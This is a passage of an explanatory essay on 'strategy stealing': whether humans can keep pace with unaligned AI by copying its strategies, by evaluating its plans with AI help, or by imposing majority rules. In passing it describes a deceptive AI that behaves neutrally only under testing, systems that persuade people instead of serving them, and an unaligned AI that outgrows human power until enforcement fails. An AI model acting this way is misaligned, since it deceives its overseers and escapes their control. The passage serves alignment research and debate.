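Wei Dai noticed that the 2019 post combined two different questions. Christiano had asked whether people's AI systems could match the strategies of every other agent in the world. Hubinger mostly asked whether copies of one AI system would serve different values equally well. Hubinger expects the answers to agree if most early advanced systems are similar, since developers will often copy existing designs rather than invent new ones. But an AI that serves all of its owner's values equally well could still lose to an unaligned system with a better design.

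Another commenter on the 2019 post asked why people couldn't just tell the AI to hold back on the goals it understood until it had worked out the others. An owner without rivals could do that, but one with rivals would lose market share while waiting, so the test matters most where competition is fierce.

Someone must also choose which goals to test. Hubinger would include the values that people might want AI systems to pursue. If a company tested only profit, sales and market share, a system that neglected everything else its owner cared about could pass.

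### Copying how an AI thinks

One possible remedy is to copy how an AI system thinks instead of what it does. An AI might gain power by its own measure from a plan to kill all humans, while humans would gain nothing by carrying out that plan. But *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* suggests that humans might be able to copy the patterns of thought that produced the plan and use them to increase their own power. *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games* similarly suggests that an action should count as a general method for getting resources from one's circumstances.

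The remedy helps when a rival's plan suits only its own position or goals. It is less useful if equally good thinking achieves more in attack than in defence. For example, designing a virus with some method could take a week, while designing the vaccine with the same method might take a year. The remedy also does not help the cautious player in the button game, who already knows exactly how B is thinking.

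People who want to copy an AI's strategy also have to know what it is. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* describes finding this out as one purpose of interpretability research, which tries to work out what happens inside AI systems. But knowing the strategy may not be enough to copy it. For example, the Go-playing program AlphaGo searches through large numbers of possible moves, and a human player who understood the method perfectly could not do that search in their head.

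He could use a computer, and in Christiano's argument humans do have capable AI systems on their side. But they may then have to approve plans they cannot follow. In the discussion of Christiano's post, Wei Dai distinguished between understanding a plan and evaluating it. A board of directors understands a plan if its members grasp the reasons themselves, perhaps after an AI has explained them. It evaluates the plan if it uses some procedure to score it, possibly with the help of AI assistants. Evaluation lets people use much more complicated strategies, but they keep their influence only if the assistants are trustworthy, because a board that accepts bad scores is in effect letting its assistants decide.

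Hubinger wants to reduce the number of plans that people must judge one by one. Some strategies that an AI needs to stay competitive may be hard to justify to a human overseer, even if they are harmless. He hopes that researchers can separate the part of a system that searches for good actions from the part that contains its goal. If they could verify that the search favours no particular goal, they could let the system use it freely. A commenter on the 2019 post doubted that the two parts could be separated cleanly. Another warned that a deceptive system might behave neutrally only during testing. Hubinger replied that the measure applies to the system's internal procedure, not its output, but he accepted that a system planning far enough ahead could still cheat.

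Humans can also keep up without copying. It may be easier to train a system to convince people that it did what they wanted than to train it to actually do it. *A Rough Perspective on Strategy Stealing* treats technical safety research as an attempt to reverse this difference, so that companies can make as much money from systems that serve people as from systems that don't. It compares this to climate policy, where engineers can make clean energy cheaper while governments restrict pollution. If serving people costs nothing extra, most companies will presumably choose to do it, and the few that don't won't grow any faster.

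### Rules that a majority imposes

A majority can also stop a minority from using a strategy that the majority doesn't want to copy. Christiano thinks a large coalition of humans could do this in practice. If one shopkeeper in a hundred burns down his competitors' shops, the other 99 can have him arrested instead of committing arson themselves.

Rules may protect a majority better than copying would. In the number-guessing game from *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*, even a bare majority that secretly agrees on its choice can expect nearly the whole prize. A rule that took away both buttons would also help in Wei Dai's button game. A would then pass and get 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 2 = 2.5 instead of 2. B would fall from 3 to 1.5 and would never agree, so somebody would have to impose the rule, and B might threaten ruin to prevent that too.

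Carlsmith considers countering growth-only agents by banning their creation or by limiting space colonisation, population growth, new technology or military power. He finds these measures frightening because they require a great deal of foresight and control, and because the people in charge might produce a tyranny or a stagnant world instead of the careful system its supporters imagined. An audience member added that a civilisation that had restrained itself might lose to aliens that had not, and Carlsmith agreed that it would if it met any. He still concludes that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on growth-only values.

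The commenter's estimate suggests how much risk might be acceptable. Suppose that doing nothing would lose 20% of the future's value, that controls would prevent all of this loss if they worked, and that a permanent tyranny would be as bad as losing everything. Controls would then be worth having only if their chance of leading to such a tyranny was below 20%. If a tyranny would instead preserve half of the future's value, the limit would be 40%.

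Whoever enforces the rules also becomes very powerful, because a body that can prevent any new agent from growing has an enormous range by almost anyone's values, whether or not it uses its power well. Permanent rules would commit the future to what people want now, which flexible influence is supposed to avoid. Rules that can be repealed let later generations correct mistakes, but an agent that has grown within the rules may be able to get them repealed too.

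The majority also has to act while it is still a majority. If an unaligned AI's power keeps growing faster than human power, the AI will eventually hold more than half of the total. Long before that, it may be strong enough to make enforcement too dangerous, especially if it is less averse than people are to an outcome that ruins both sides.
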